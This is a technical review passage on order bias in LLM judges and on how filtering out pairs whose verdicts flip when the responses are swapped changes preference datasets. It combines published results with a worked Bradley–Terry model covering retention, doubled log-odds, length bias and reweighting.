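| Judge | One order: coverage / accuracy | Lenient: coverage / accuracy | Strict: coverage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% / 84.5% | 87.0% / 88.4% | 80.8% / 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% / 88.5% | 85.2% / 89.3% | 76.7% / 91.4% |
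| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% / 87.8% | 81.3% / 91.6% | 79.4% / 92.8% |
| VIEScore | 94.3% / 72.6% | 68.0% / 81.9% | 63.5% / 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.1% / 49.9% | 34.0% / 34.4% | 31.1% / 36.7% |

The strict rule gives more accurate labels for four of the five judges, with the largest gain (10 points) for VIEScore. Huang and colleagues nevertheless say that the rule filters the instability without resolving it. The rule corrects no labels, because every winner it keeps is the one the judge had already picked in the original order. Accuracy rises only because the rule removes pairs with less accurate labels, and the developer still doesn't know which response is better on those pairs.

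The table also shows that the discarded labels were often little better than chance. With one order, GPT-5.5 gave a correct winner on 78.3% of all pairs (92.7% × 84.5%). Under the strict rule, it did so on 71.9%. The filter removed winners from 11.9% of pairs, and correct winners fell by 6.4 points, so about 54% of the removed labels were right. The same calculation gives 52% for VIEScore, 56% for Gemini and Qwen3.5, and 66% for Kimi. A developer with only one verdict per pair would have trained on these labels.

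This is good evidence for filtering over using a single order, but weaker evidence against averaging. On a flipped pair, only one of the two verdicts matches the human preference. If the order of the responses is unrelated to their quality, the original verdict will be right half the time, however strong the judge's underlying preference is. The judge's probabilities may still favour the better response, as they did for many of Llama's inconsistent pairs in the last section. Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two rules used verdicts, so it doesn't show whether probabilities would have recovered the discarded pairs.

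Partial changes look more worth keeping. Labels for the pairs that only the lenient rule keeps were right about 81% of the time for GPT-5.5, 70% for Gemini and 71% for VIEScore. Those rates are lower than for consistent pairs but well above chance. They are rough, because each of these judges has only about 20 to 40 such pairs if the coverage figures refer to the 438 pairs with a clear human preference. Kimi and Qwen3.5 had too few such pairs for a useful estimate.

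Supporters of filtering have to explain one exception, Qwen3.5, whose accuracy fell from 49.9% to 36.7% under the strict rule. When it picked the same edit in both orders, it usually picked the one that humans had rejected. With roughly 136 pairs, a result that far below 50% is unlikely to be chance. Filtering raises accuracy only when the judge's stable preferences are mostly right, and the retention rate doesn't show whether they are.

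In another test, Huang and colleagues added a note to the prompt claiming that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the edits. When the note backed the edit that humans had rejected, agreement with humans fell by 19 to 29 points for every judge. If the note supported the same edit in both orders, the wrong verdict could stay the same and get past the filter, as with the wordiness bias in the last section.

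### Filtering criteria instead of pairs

A developer doesn't have to discard a whole pair when only part of the judgement is unstable. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two pieces of code a human would prefer. It applies its consistency filter to single criteria, such as whether a program handles errors or whether its output is easy to read.

A model writes a list of criteria for the task. The judge then compares the two responses on each criterion and answers A, B, tie or insufficient evidence. If it answers tie, another step tries to split the criterion into more specific ones. The judge repeats every comparison with the responses swapped, and a script deletes each criterion on which the verdicts don't match. A final call receives the two responses and the remaining criteria, and returns an overall winner or a tie.

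If 5 of a pair's 20 criteria give verdicts that depend on the order, the final judge still gets the other 15, and the pair stays in the dataset. Discarding every pair with an unstable criterion would leave very few pairs. Li and colleagues report that their filter removed at least one criterion from 92.9% of the 3,785 validation samples. With about 20 criteria per sample, even a modest removal rate affects nearly every sample.

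The overall removal rate is less clear. Li and colleagues say that the filter removed 25,464 criterion judgements, or about 34%. But the pool shrank by only 19,666, or 26%, from 75,177 to 55,511. The published figures aren't enough to explain the difference.

Before filtering, A won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and B won 31.5%; afterwards, A won 40.3% and B won 42.0%. When Li and colleagues counted which response won more criteria in each sample, A went from leading by 17.3 points to trailing by 0.9, close to the human split, in which A led by 1.6 points. These changes show that the filter removed a lean towards the first position, but not that the remaining verdicts are correct. The filter should remove this lean by design, because a verdict that must match in both orders can't depend on which response came first.

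Accuracy is the more useful test, and adding the filter raised agreement with human preferences from 63.6% to 64.6%, or about 38 more correct predictions out of 3,785. This modestly supports criterion-level filtering, though a gain this small could partly be noise. The final call also shows the responses in only one order, so the overall winner can still depend on position even when every criterion is stable.

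### Calls per kept label

If a developer judges every pair in both orders and keeps a share r of them, each kept label takes 2/r calls. That is about 2.3 calls at the 88.5% retention rate for music, and 5 at a 40% rate. Counterbalancing takes two calls per label regardless of how many pairs flip. With 100,000 calls, a developer could get 100,000 single-order labels, 50,000 averaged labels, or 20,000 filtered labels at 40% retention.

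Discarding can leave far fewer pairs than that. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges from different model families, 55.4% of tests that showed a pair in both orders produced different winners. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), five judges compared 1,345 pairs of responses on which the scoring rubric gave conflicting answers and didn't say how to weigh them. The judges kept the same winner on only 4.6% to 13.1% of these pairs.

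| Source | Retention rate | Calls per kept label |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, musicality | 88.5% | 2.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 2.6 |
| Ai and colleagues, average of eight judges | 68.6% | 2.9 |
| *Who Judges Matters* | 44.6% | 4.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | 31.1% | 6.4 |
| *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, GLM-4-9B | 13.1% | 15 |
| *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 4.6% | 43 |

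The rates aren't fully comparable, because the first and third rows count stable ties as kept, while Huang and colleagues' rows count only winners. Ties also increase the number of calls needed per label for DPO. Of the prompt-following labels that Ma and colleagues kept, 22.7% were ties, so each label with a winner took about 2.8 calls instead of 2.2.

A developer can reduce the number of calls by sometimes skipping the second one. Under the strict rule, a pair that ties in the first call cannot end up with a winner, so the script can drop it immediately. Knowing the judge's position bias can save more calls. When clip A won on musicality despite coming first, the position Qwen3-Omni didn't favour, the swapped call confirmed the win about 98% of the time. Accepting those wins without a second call would have reduced the average from 2 calls per pair to about 1.5. The developer would first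 have to test enough pairs in both orders to know which position the judge favours.

Supporters of filtering can reasonably accept making two or three judge calls when calls are cheap and new pairs are plentiful. They can even count the lowest retention rates as a success. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, the judges were 100% accurate in both orders on control pairs that the rubric decided. Instability appeared where the instructions left the answer open, which is where a developer would want a filter to remove labels.

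The pairs that remained are harder to defend. On the conflicting pairs, all 577 consistent choices across the five judges went to the response that won more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding that way. When the two responses won the same number of criteria, no pair was consistent, so the filter left only labels that followed the banned rule.

Filtering can also change whose preferences a dataset represents. In *Who Judges Matters*, Qwen contributed many more consistent pairs than Gemma, so keeping only those pairs gave Qwen more influence over the panel's result. The measured preference linked to model family rose to 0.211, about three times the estimate from all pairs, where a pair whose winner changes counts as zero. Dropping those zeros alone would roughly double a simple average. The paper reports the higher figure only as a sensitivity check because the filter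 selects pairs by the judge's own answers.

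## A worked model of what the filter keeps

Some of the changes that a consistency filter makes to a dataset follow from the rule itself, whichever judge supplies the verdicts. The results below are calculated from the Bradley–Terry model with an order term and are not measurements or published findings. For simplicity, they assume that the judge never declares a tie and that its two calls are independent, given a pair's preference gap Δ and order effect b.

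### Retention and label odds

In this model, X wins with probability σ(Δ + b) in the favoured position and σ(Δ − b) in the other. Multiplying the probabilities for the two calls gives

P(X wins twice) = e^Δ / (2(cosh Δ + cosh b))

P(Y wins twice) = e^(−Δ) / (2(cosh Δ + cosh b))

where cosh z = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, which equals 1 at zero and grows equally fast in both directions. The sum of the two probabilities is the retention rate:

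retention = cosh Δ / (cosh Δ + cosh b).

Their ratio gives the odds that a kept pair has X as its winner, which are e^(2Δ).

The odds of two wins for X against two wins for Y are the product of the odds in each order, e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b), so the order effect b cancels. The order effect determines how many pairs with a given gap survive, but doesn't affect the labels of those that do.

However, the log-odds are now 2Δ instead of Δ. If a judge with no order effect would favour X at 2.7 to 1, the kept labels favour X at 7.4 to 1. The log-odds would double even with b = 0, because requiring two agreeing verdicts squares the odds. The table shows both effects for b = 1.

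| Preference gap Δ | Retention rate | P(X wins) with no order effect, σ(Δ) | P(X wins) among kept labels, σ(2Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

An order effect of 1 is typical. Xu and colleagues fitted position terms for fifteen judges, ranging from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with a median size of 0.95. The sign does not affect retention, since cosh(b) = cosh(−b).

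The filter keeps exactly 50% of pairs whenever Δ and b are the same size, so the retention rate alone is a poor guide to label quality. If the judge picks at random on every call (Δ = b = 0), the filter keeps half the pairs, and their labels are worthless. When Δ = b = 3, it also keeps half, but 99.8% of the kept labels match the judge's preference.

### What happens to a mixed dataset

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs at each of three gaps, and b is again 1. The filter keeps 1,602 of the 3,000 pairs.

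| Preference gap Δ | Pairs before | Pairs kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 393 | 33% | 25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | 31% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 709 | 33% | 44% |

The average gap rises modestly, from 1.0 to 1.2. The doubling has a larger effect, raising the average log-odds in the kept labels to 2.4. The dataset looks as if it came from a much more decisive judge, and the loss of close pairs accounts for only a small part of this.

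A larger order effect makes the filter more selective. With b = 3, it keeps only 495 pairs, and the shares become 18%, 27% and 55%. But as b grows, the retention rates shrink almost in proportion to one another, so the closest group never falls below 16% of the kept set.

The filter therefore doesn't remove exact ties. In the example, 393 pairs on which the judge has no preference pass the filter because two arbitrary verdicts happened to agree, so their winners are arbitrary. In a stress test, Cai and colleagues added artificial judges that pick the first response 90% of the time, whatever it contains. Such a judge picks the same response in both orders on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so from 1,000 pairs the filter would keep about 180 labels that contain no information about the responses.

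### How a length bias gets through

For a judge that rewards length, the gap Δ is the quality difference plus a length bonus.

The filter can be more likely to keep a pair when length bias misleads the judge. Suppose X is better by 0.5, but Y is longer and the judge's length bonus moves the gap to −1.5. With b = 1, the filter keeps this pair 60% of the time, and 95% of the kept labels are wrong. If the two responses had the same length, the gap would be 0.5, and the filter would keep the pair only 42% of the time, with 73% of the kept labels right.

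The filter also makes the error more one-sided. Y would win 77% of single calls made in random order, but it wins 95% of the pairs the filter keeps. The order effect sometimes outweighs the length bonus and X wins a call, but the filter discards nearly all of those wins because Y usually wins when the order is swapped.

In many datasets the longer response is sometimes the better one. Take 1,000 pairs in which length favours the better response and 1,000 in which it favours the worse one, with the same quality difference of 0.5 and length bonus of 2:

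| | One call, random order | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2,000 | 1,403 |
| Better response wins | 56% | 59% |
| Longer response wins | 83% | 98% |

Accuracy improves slightly, so a developer who checked the labels against human preferences would conclude that the filter had helped. But the labels now indicate little more than which response was longer. If the longer response were usually the worse one, accuracy would fall instead, as it did for Qwen3.5 on edited images.

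A length bonus of 2 is large but not absurd, since Xu and colleagues fitted wordiness coefficients as high as 1.78, for Llama-3.1-8B. That value depends on their starting assumptions about quality, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

### When the order effect differs by task

Retention also varies with b. At Δ = 1, the filter keeps 58% of pairs if b = 0.5 and 29% if b = 2. Suppose a judge has the smaller order effect on coding questions and the larger one on creative writing. If a dataset is split evenly between the two tasks, about two-thirds of the pairs the filter keeps will be coding questions, even though the judge's preferences are equally strong on both.

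The loss of writing pairs doesn't buy better labels. Because b cancels, 88% of the kept labels match the judge's preference on either task.

Differences this large do occur. The estimates of b for Claude Haiku 4.5 were +0.05 on answers to factual questions and −4.7 on SummEval's summaries. At a gap of 1, the formula gives retention rates of 61% and 3%, respectively. With the cruder SummEval estimate from the flip counts, −3.3, the SummEval rate rises to 10%, still far below 61%.

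The SummEval data also allow a rough check of the formula against real verdicts. If each of the three judges that Zhang and colleagues tested saw all 1,000 pairs, and we leave out partial changes, GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 69% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 89% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10%. With the paper's estimates of b, the formula reproduces these rates if the judges' typical gaps were about 2.0, 2.8 and 2.5 respectively. Those gaps are similar, so differences in order effect could explain most of the difference in retention.

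This is encouraging but weak support for the model, because the consistent pairs include stable ties and one typical gap is a crude summary of 1,000 pairs. Using the flip-count estimate of b would also lower Haiku's implied gap from 2.5 to 1.1.

### Ties and varying order effects

In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the judge can declare a tie, but a strict filter still doubles the log-odds because the probability of a tie cancels from the odds.

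Allowing ties does change retention. Suppose a tie is as likely as a win for either response when the judge has no preference and no order effect. With b = 1, a strict filter then keeps 19%, 25% and 41% of pairs at gaps of 0, 1 and 2. After filtering, these gaps would make up 22%, 30% and 48% of the earlier three-part dataset, a somewhat stronger tilt towards wide gaps than without ties.

The doubling also holds when the order effect differs from pair to pair, because b cancels within each pair. The retention rate then depends on each pair's own b, so calculating it from a single average b will give a somewhat wrong rate.

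### Dependence between the calls

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) says that models allowing dependence between comparisons are more realistic than the standard ones, but harder to fit.

Some of this dependence is harmless. A pair may have a quirk, such as an unusual tone in one response, that moves the judge's verdict the same way in both orders. The quirk is then part of that pair's Δ, and the formulas still hold for the pair.

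Halving the log-odds among kept labels underestimates the average gap when a developer treats pairs with different gaps as if they had the same one, for example because the same two models wrote them. Cai and colleagues simulated this by adding a random shift with a standard deviation of 1 to each pair's log-odds, the same in both orders. With an average gap of 1 and b = 1, these shifts reduce the log-odds among kept labels from 2 to 1.48, so halving gives 0.74. Some shortfall would occur even without the filter, since unfiltered labels with no order effect would have log-odds of 0.83.

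A more serious problem is that one call may influence the other. A script might ask for both orders in the same conversation, where the judge can see its earlier answer and repeat it. The filter would then keep more pairs, but the labels would be no more accurate.

A developer can test whether the calls are independent by running each order several times in separate conversations. If X wins a share p of the runs in one order and q in the other, independent calls should agree pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the time. If the calls in the actual two-order test agree clearly more often than that, they aren't independent.

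### A judge with no randomness

At temperature zero, a judge is supposed to give its more probable verdict every time. X wins in the order that favours it if Δ + b is positive, and in the other order if Δ − b is positive. If b is positive, the filter therefore keeps exactly the pairs for which |Δ| is greater than b, because only then do the two verdicts agree.

One formula covers both random and deterministic verdicts when the judge answers with a single token. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between the two verdicts by T, so Δ/T and b/T replace Δ and b. The table uses b = 1 and gives the retention rate, followed by the share of kept labels that match the judge's preference.

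| Temperature | Gap of 0.5: kept / matching | Gap of 1.5: kept / matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% / 73% | 60% / 95% |
| 0.5 | 29% / 88% | 73% / 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 12% / 98% | 88% / over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0% / no labels | 100% / 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the filter more reliable at rejecting close pairs, and no exact ties pass by chance if the judge is deterministic. But the filter can then remove every pair with a certain gap from the dataset, even though the judge has a definite preference on each one. This happens in the last row at a gap of 0.5.

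The same reasoning suggests another explanation for a judge like Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were stable on reruns but not when the order changed. Its underlying order effect may be only moderate. Without randomness, any b larger than the gap changes the winner every time the order is swapped, so repeated verdicts can make the effect look huge.

Real judges fall between the two extremes. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, the judge's probability of picking the first response was between 0.2 and 0.8 on 43% of pairs, so resampling those pairs would often change the verdict. GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1. For a judge that steady, the sharp threshold is probably the better approximation on most pairs.

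### Reweighting and halving

One correction that follows from the formulas is to weight each kept pair by 1/retention, which restores the original mix. In the three-part dataset, the weights are 2.54, 2.00 and 1.41, and each group again counts as 1,000 pairs. Reweighting does not change the labels, however, so their log-odds are still doubled.

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to the kept labels gets strength differences that are twice as large as they should be, and can correct them by dividing by two. When training a reward model, the developer can make the same correction in the loss by using σ(2m) as the probability of the kept label, where m is the reward gap the model predicts. Halving changes the predicted win probabilities but not the ranking.

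This correction closely resembles conditional likelihood, a statistical method in which an analyst restricts the data to cases where an unwanted quantity cancels. Xu and colleagues cite papers by Andersen (1970) and Chamberlain (1980) for the general method. Cai and colleagues credit the order term to Davidson and Beaver, who added it to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977.

The method splits the two-order test data into consistent pairs, where the winning response depends only on Δ, and flipped pairs, where the winning position depends only on b. The flip counts alone were therefore enough to estimate b.

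Standard reward-model training and DPO mistakenly treat a kept label as an ordinary single verdict. An analyst using conditional likelihood would write the probability of a kept label as σ(2Δ), and the doubling would cause no error.

A developer needs Δ and b for each pair to calculate exact weights. On a leaderboard, the fitted strengths can supply Δ. For training data with one kept label per pair, the developer usually knows only the retention rate for visible groups, such as tasks. In the coding and writing example, weights of 1.73 and 3.44 would restore the even split between tasks, but close pairs would still be too rare within each task.

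Halving the fitted gap can also fail on small datasets, because the filter removes most upsets, the cases in which the weaker model wins. Suppose two models differ by a gap of 2 and have 50 kept comparisons. The chance that the weaker model wins none of them is 40%, compared with 0.2% for 50 unfiltered verdicts with no order effect. With no upsets, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so halving it doesn't help. Cai and colleagues check for this problem in their human data, and fit human comparisons alone only when a chain of wins leads from every model to every other.

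Neither correction restores pairs that the filter never keeps. With a deterministic judge, pairs below the threshold have a retention rate of zero, so there are none to reweight, and halving only rescales the labels that remain.

Groups that the filter almost never keeps are nearly as hard to repair. At Δ = 0 and b = 4, the filter keeps only about 35 of 1,000 pairs, each with a weight of 28. The weighted total is right, but it still rests on only 35 comparisons, and any unusual feature of one pair counts 28 times.

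The length bias also remains after both corrections. In the example where length misled the judge, the kept labels have log-odds of −3, and halving them gives −1.5, which still favours the worse response.

The weights also depend on b, which cancels out of the kept labels, so a developer who saved only those labels can't work out the weights from them. A developer who also saved the flipped pairs can estimate b, but could instead average the two verdicts on every pair and need no weights.

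## Which pairs flip in practice, and which errors pass the filter

In the worked model, close pairs flip more often than clear ones, and flips are more common on tasks where the order effect is large, so a consistency filter changes the mix of pairs in a dataset as well as its size. Experiments with real judges mostly agree with the model on both points. They also suggest that some judges get many pairs wrong in both orders, and the filter keeps those pairs.

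### Flips across 15 judges

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software development benchmark. Each judge compared a candidate model's answer with a baseline answer to the same question, and saw each pair in both orders. The baseline answers came from Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and from a human on DevBench.

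Shi and colleagues reported three measures for each judge. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the responses are swapped, so it is roughly the retention rate. To measure repetition stability, they sent the same prompt three times at temperature 1 and averaged the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Preference fairness measures the direction of the flips, and its formula simplifies to the share of pairs that flip to the second position minus the share that flip to the first.

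Random variation between reruns can't explain most of the flips. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave the same answer on nearly every rerun (a repetition stability of 1.00), but its verdict stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped on only 76% of pairs.

Retention can also differ greatly between tasks for the same judge. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of MT-Bench pairs and 23% of DevBench pairs. Llama 4 Scout, one of several extra models that Shi and colleagues tested, was consistent on 79% and 12%. Filtering an equal mix of the two benchmarks with Llama 4 Scout would leave a set in which 87% of the pairs came from MT-Bench. Its preference fairness on DevBench was 0.88, so nearly all of its inconsistent pairs there were flips to the second position rather than partial changes.

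Shi and colleagues tested whether close pairs flip more, using the judges' verdicts to measure closeness. A candidate model got one point for each pair it won in both orders and half a point for each stable tie or inconsistent pair. Its win rate was its total points divided by the number of pairs, and the quality gap was the distance between that win rate and one half. They found that consistency was lowest when the win rate was near one half and rose towards either extreme.

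This measure is partly circular, because every flipped pair pulls the win rate towards one half. Suppose that there are no ties, that the judge is consistent on a share c of pairs, and that the candidate wins a share w of those. Then

quality gap = c × |w − ½|.

The gap can't exceed half the consistency rate, so a candidate with a gap of 0.4 must have a consistency of at least 80%, whatever causes the flips. Small gaps are better evidence because they don't force consistency to be low. A candidate that wins half of its consistent pairs has a gap of zero at any level of consistency. But the gap measures how far apart two models are on a task, averaged over 10 questions on MT-Bench, not how far apart two individual responses are.

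Shi and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict consistency and removed one factor at a time to see how much worse it fit. The table gives the resulting rise in unexplained variation.

| Factor removed | MT-Bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25% | 153% |
| Quality gap | 25% | 24% |
| Candidate model | 3% | 3% |
| Task | 2% | not in the final model |
| Average answer length | 0.1% | 0.5% |

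The lengths of the question and of the whole prompt mattered so little that the selection procedure dropped them. The regression also tests whether pairs with long answers flip more often than pairs with short ones, and they hardly do. It doesn't test whether the judge favours the longer answer within a pair. A judge with that bias would give wordy models higher win rates, and its preference would appear in the regression as a quality gap. The finding is therefore compatible with the earlier example in which length decided nearly every kept label.

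### Flips measured against human ratings

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid the circularity by measuring the gap with human ratings. They used 200 texts from each of two collections. CLEAR contains excerpts from school reading material. Teachers had compared these excerpts in pairs and picked the one that was easier for students to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that human graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six judges compared the texts in both orders.

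Brocai and Becker's consistency figures can be read as retention rates. The table gives them for the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and the quarter with the widest gap, along with the share of flips that favored the first position. The ASAP groups are only roughly quarters because the scores are whole numbers and many essays tie.

| Judge | CLEAR: closest / widest | CLEAR: flips to first position | ASAP: closest / widest | ASAP: flips to first position |
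|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% / 90% | 61% | 74% / 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% / 96% | 97% | 62% / 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% / 92% | 89% | 65% / 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% / 97% | 89% | 77% / 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% / 46% | 100% | 19% / 53% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% / 96% | 99% | 78% / 95% | 86% |

Every judge flipped more often on close pairs, but how much filtering changes the mix of close and wide pairs depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 80% of all CLEAR pairs, and filtering would shift the mix only mildly, with the closest quarter of pairs making up 21% of the remaining dataset and the widest quarter 30%. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22%, and the same two groups would make up about 10% and 52%. The retention formula predicts this pattern, since a larger order effect makes the filter more selective.

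The direction of the flips also rules out noise as the main cause for most judges, because noise alone would split the flips evenly between the two positions. Four of the six judges favoured a different position on each collection. GPT-5.4-mini's flips went almost entirely to the first position on CLEAR and almost entirely to the second on ASAP, so a developer who had measured its order effect on one collection would have predicted the wrong direction on the other.

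The share of pairs kept rises more gradually with the human rating gap than the simplest version of the model predicts. Brocai and Becker ran the four open models without randomness, which in the worked model gives a sharp threshold between kept and discarded pairs. With Gemma-3-12B on CLEAR, however, the filter kept 57% of the closest quarter of pairs and discarded 4% of the widest quarter. The human rating gap differs from the judge's own preference gap, and the order effect probably varies from pair to pair. Brocai and Becker suspect that flips on wide pairs reflect real disagreement with people, because the judge sees little difference between some items that humans rank far apart.

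### Why close pairs can matter less for rankings than for training

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do very little harm to a ranking. In a Bradley–Terry model, if Δ is the gap between two items' scores, the two verdicts have probabilities σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), whose logarithms differ by |Δ|. At a gap of 0.1, the wrong winner is nearly as likely as the right one, so a wrong verdict barely conflicts with the model. The right winner is about 20 times as likely when the gap is 3, so a wrong verdict there is strong evidence that the judge made an error.

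In a simulation to check the argument, every judge agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more of a judge's errors were on wide pairs, the less closely its ranking matched the true one.

The real judges show the same pattern, although there are only 12 combinations of judge and collection. A judge's consistency on the widest quarter had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one. For consistency on the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance with so few points. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-4B's ranking on CLEAR matched the teachers' ranking about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69), although GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on more than three times as many pairs.

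A flipped pair counts as a tie in these rankings, so Gemma's result is evidence that counterbalancing can recover a decent ranking from a judge with a huge order effect. It doesn't show how well a ranking based only on the consistent pairs would have done. The nearest test is on ASAP, where Brocai and Becker left out the pairs of essays with equal human scores, and every judge's correlation with the human ranking rose by 0.01 to 0.06. That suggests a ranking doesn't need the closest pairs, but they chose which pairs to drop by human score, not by whether the judge flipped.

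It remains unclear whether close pairs matter for training. In a ranking, each text is compared with many others, and those results help separate two close texts even if their direct comparison flips. In most training sets, the two responses appear in no other pair, so when the filter discards the pair, it also discards any information the judge could have given about how they differ.

A pair can be informative even when errors on it do little harm. In the Bradley–Terry model, if X wins with probability p, one verdict's information about the size of the gap is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so a verdict on a close pair gives more information about how far apart the responses are.

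Something similar happens when a developer trains a reward model with the loss −log σ(m), where m is the model's margin in favour of the preferred response. The gradient with respect to m has magnitude 1 − σ(m), so it is about a tenth as large at a margin of 3 as at a margin of zero. The reward model soon has little left to learn from pairs with large margins and has to learn finer distinctions from close pairs. If both responses in each pair come from the same model, close pairs may make up most of the data.

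Brocai and Becker accept part of this. They expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards compare models of nearly equal strength. They caution that their texts come from education and may not represent question answering or leaderboards. They also deliberately chose small judges.

### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

The verdicts that survive a swap are coherent with one another. Brocai and Becker counted flipped pairs as ties and searched triads of texts for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every judge on both collections. By far the most common irregularity was a triad in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. We would expect this if two small gaps add up to one that the judge can detect. But coherence is weak evidence of correctness, since a judge that always preferred the longer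 text would never produce a cycle.

Checking whether verdicts are correct requires an outside standard. Norman and colleagues, whose flip rates appeared in the first section, also compared 21 judges' verdicts with the labels of three benchmarks. They warn of a "consistency–bias paradox", in which a judge such as Qwen 3 8B is stable on reruns but strongly biased towards one position. A two-order test would expose this bias but not a wrong verdict that stays the same in both orders.

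Norman and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but their figures for JudgeBench allow an estimate. Llama 3.3 70B failed to match the benchmark's label on 33.6% of items, while its verdict changed with the order on only 25.3%. Even if it had been wrong on every item where its verdict changed, it would still have given the same wrong answer, or a tie, in both orders on another 8.3%. The table gives estimates for four judges under the more realistic assumption that the verdicts that changed were right half the time.

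| Judge | Wrong in one order | Verdict changes with order | Wrong among kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.6% | 25.3% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.4% | 38.0% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 19.6% | 22.7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 3% |

These are rough estimates, because the accuracy and flip figures come from separate runs and ties count as wrong. By these estimates, the filter improves all four judges' labels, GPT-4o-mini's the most, but more than a quarter of Llama's kept labels would still be wrong. Llama also has a higher retention rate than GPT-4o-mini, so a developer who chose between the two by retention would end up with worse labels after filtering.

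JudgeBench also shows that a pair can be hard for a judge without being close in quality. Its labels reflect objective correctness, and a correct answer is much better than an incorrect one. Yet the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama's more than tripled. The filter would discard a quarter of Llama's JudgeBench pairs, and some of those may be the pairs for which a developer most needs a correct label. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so the strongest judges may not have this problem.

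A result on one benchmark is a poor guide to the next. Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The ranking used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench the judges matched the experts' labels 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but the rate they give, about a third, explains only part of it, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figure leaves out items the experts called ties. If kappa includes those items, much of the shortfall probably comes from judges picking a winner where the experts saw none. When a judge picks the same winner in both orders on such a pair, the filter keeps a label for a preference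 the experts didn't have.

Norman and colleagues found little sign of length bias on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Xu and colleagues, who held the content fixed, found that GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equivalent answers. Both results can hold, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may be better or worse, and that variation can hide a preference for length. Norman and colleagues limit their result to the single judging template they used.

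None of these three research teams reports length, style or agreement with humans separately for kept and flipped pairs. The closest evidence on the effect of topic is that consistency differs between benchmarks. For human agreement, the closest evidence comes from the image-editing benchmark in the third section, where the removed labels were often little better than chance.

### The same dispute in surveys of people

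Researchers who study human choices have argued for much longer about whether to delete inconsistent answers. Health economists use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options, such as medical tests, that differ in price and other features. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, describe two grounds on which some researchers deleted answers they considered irrational. One was failing a test of non-satiation, the assumption that people prefer more of a good thing to less. The other was a lexicographic preference, which means choosing by the most important feature alone unless the options tie on it.

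Lancsar and Louviere advised caution about deleting suspect answers, arguing that deletion can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. They added that random utility theory, which treats each choice as partly random, might accommodate these answers.

Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked people to think aloud as they made such choices and found that respondents assumed a more expensive test was of higher quality. Someone who picked the more expensive test could therefore have had a sensible reason that the researcher's rationality check missed.

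That justification for a flip doesn't apply to an AI judge, because the order of two responses gives no information about their quality. The warnings about biased samples and lost power do apply. But the consistency filter keeps one kind of answer that health economists deleted. A judge that always picks the longer response decides on a single feature, much like a person with a lexicographic preference. It picks the same response in both orders, so the filter keeps all its labels.

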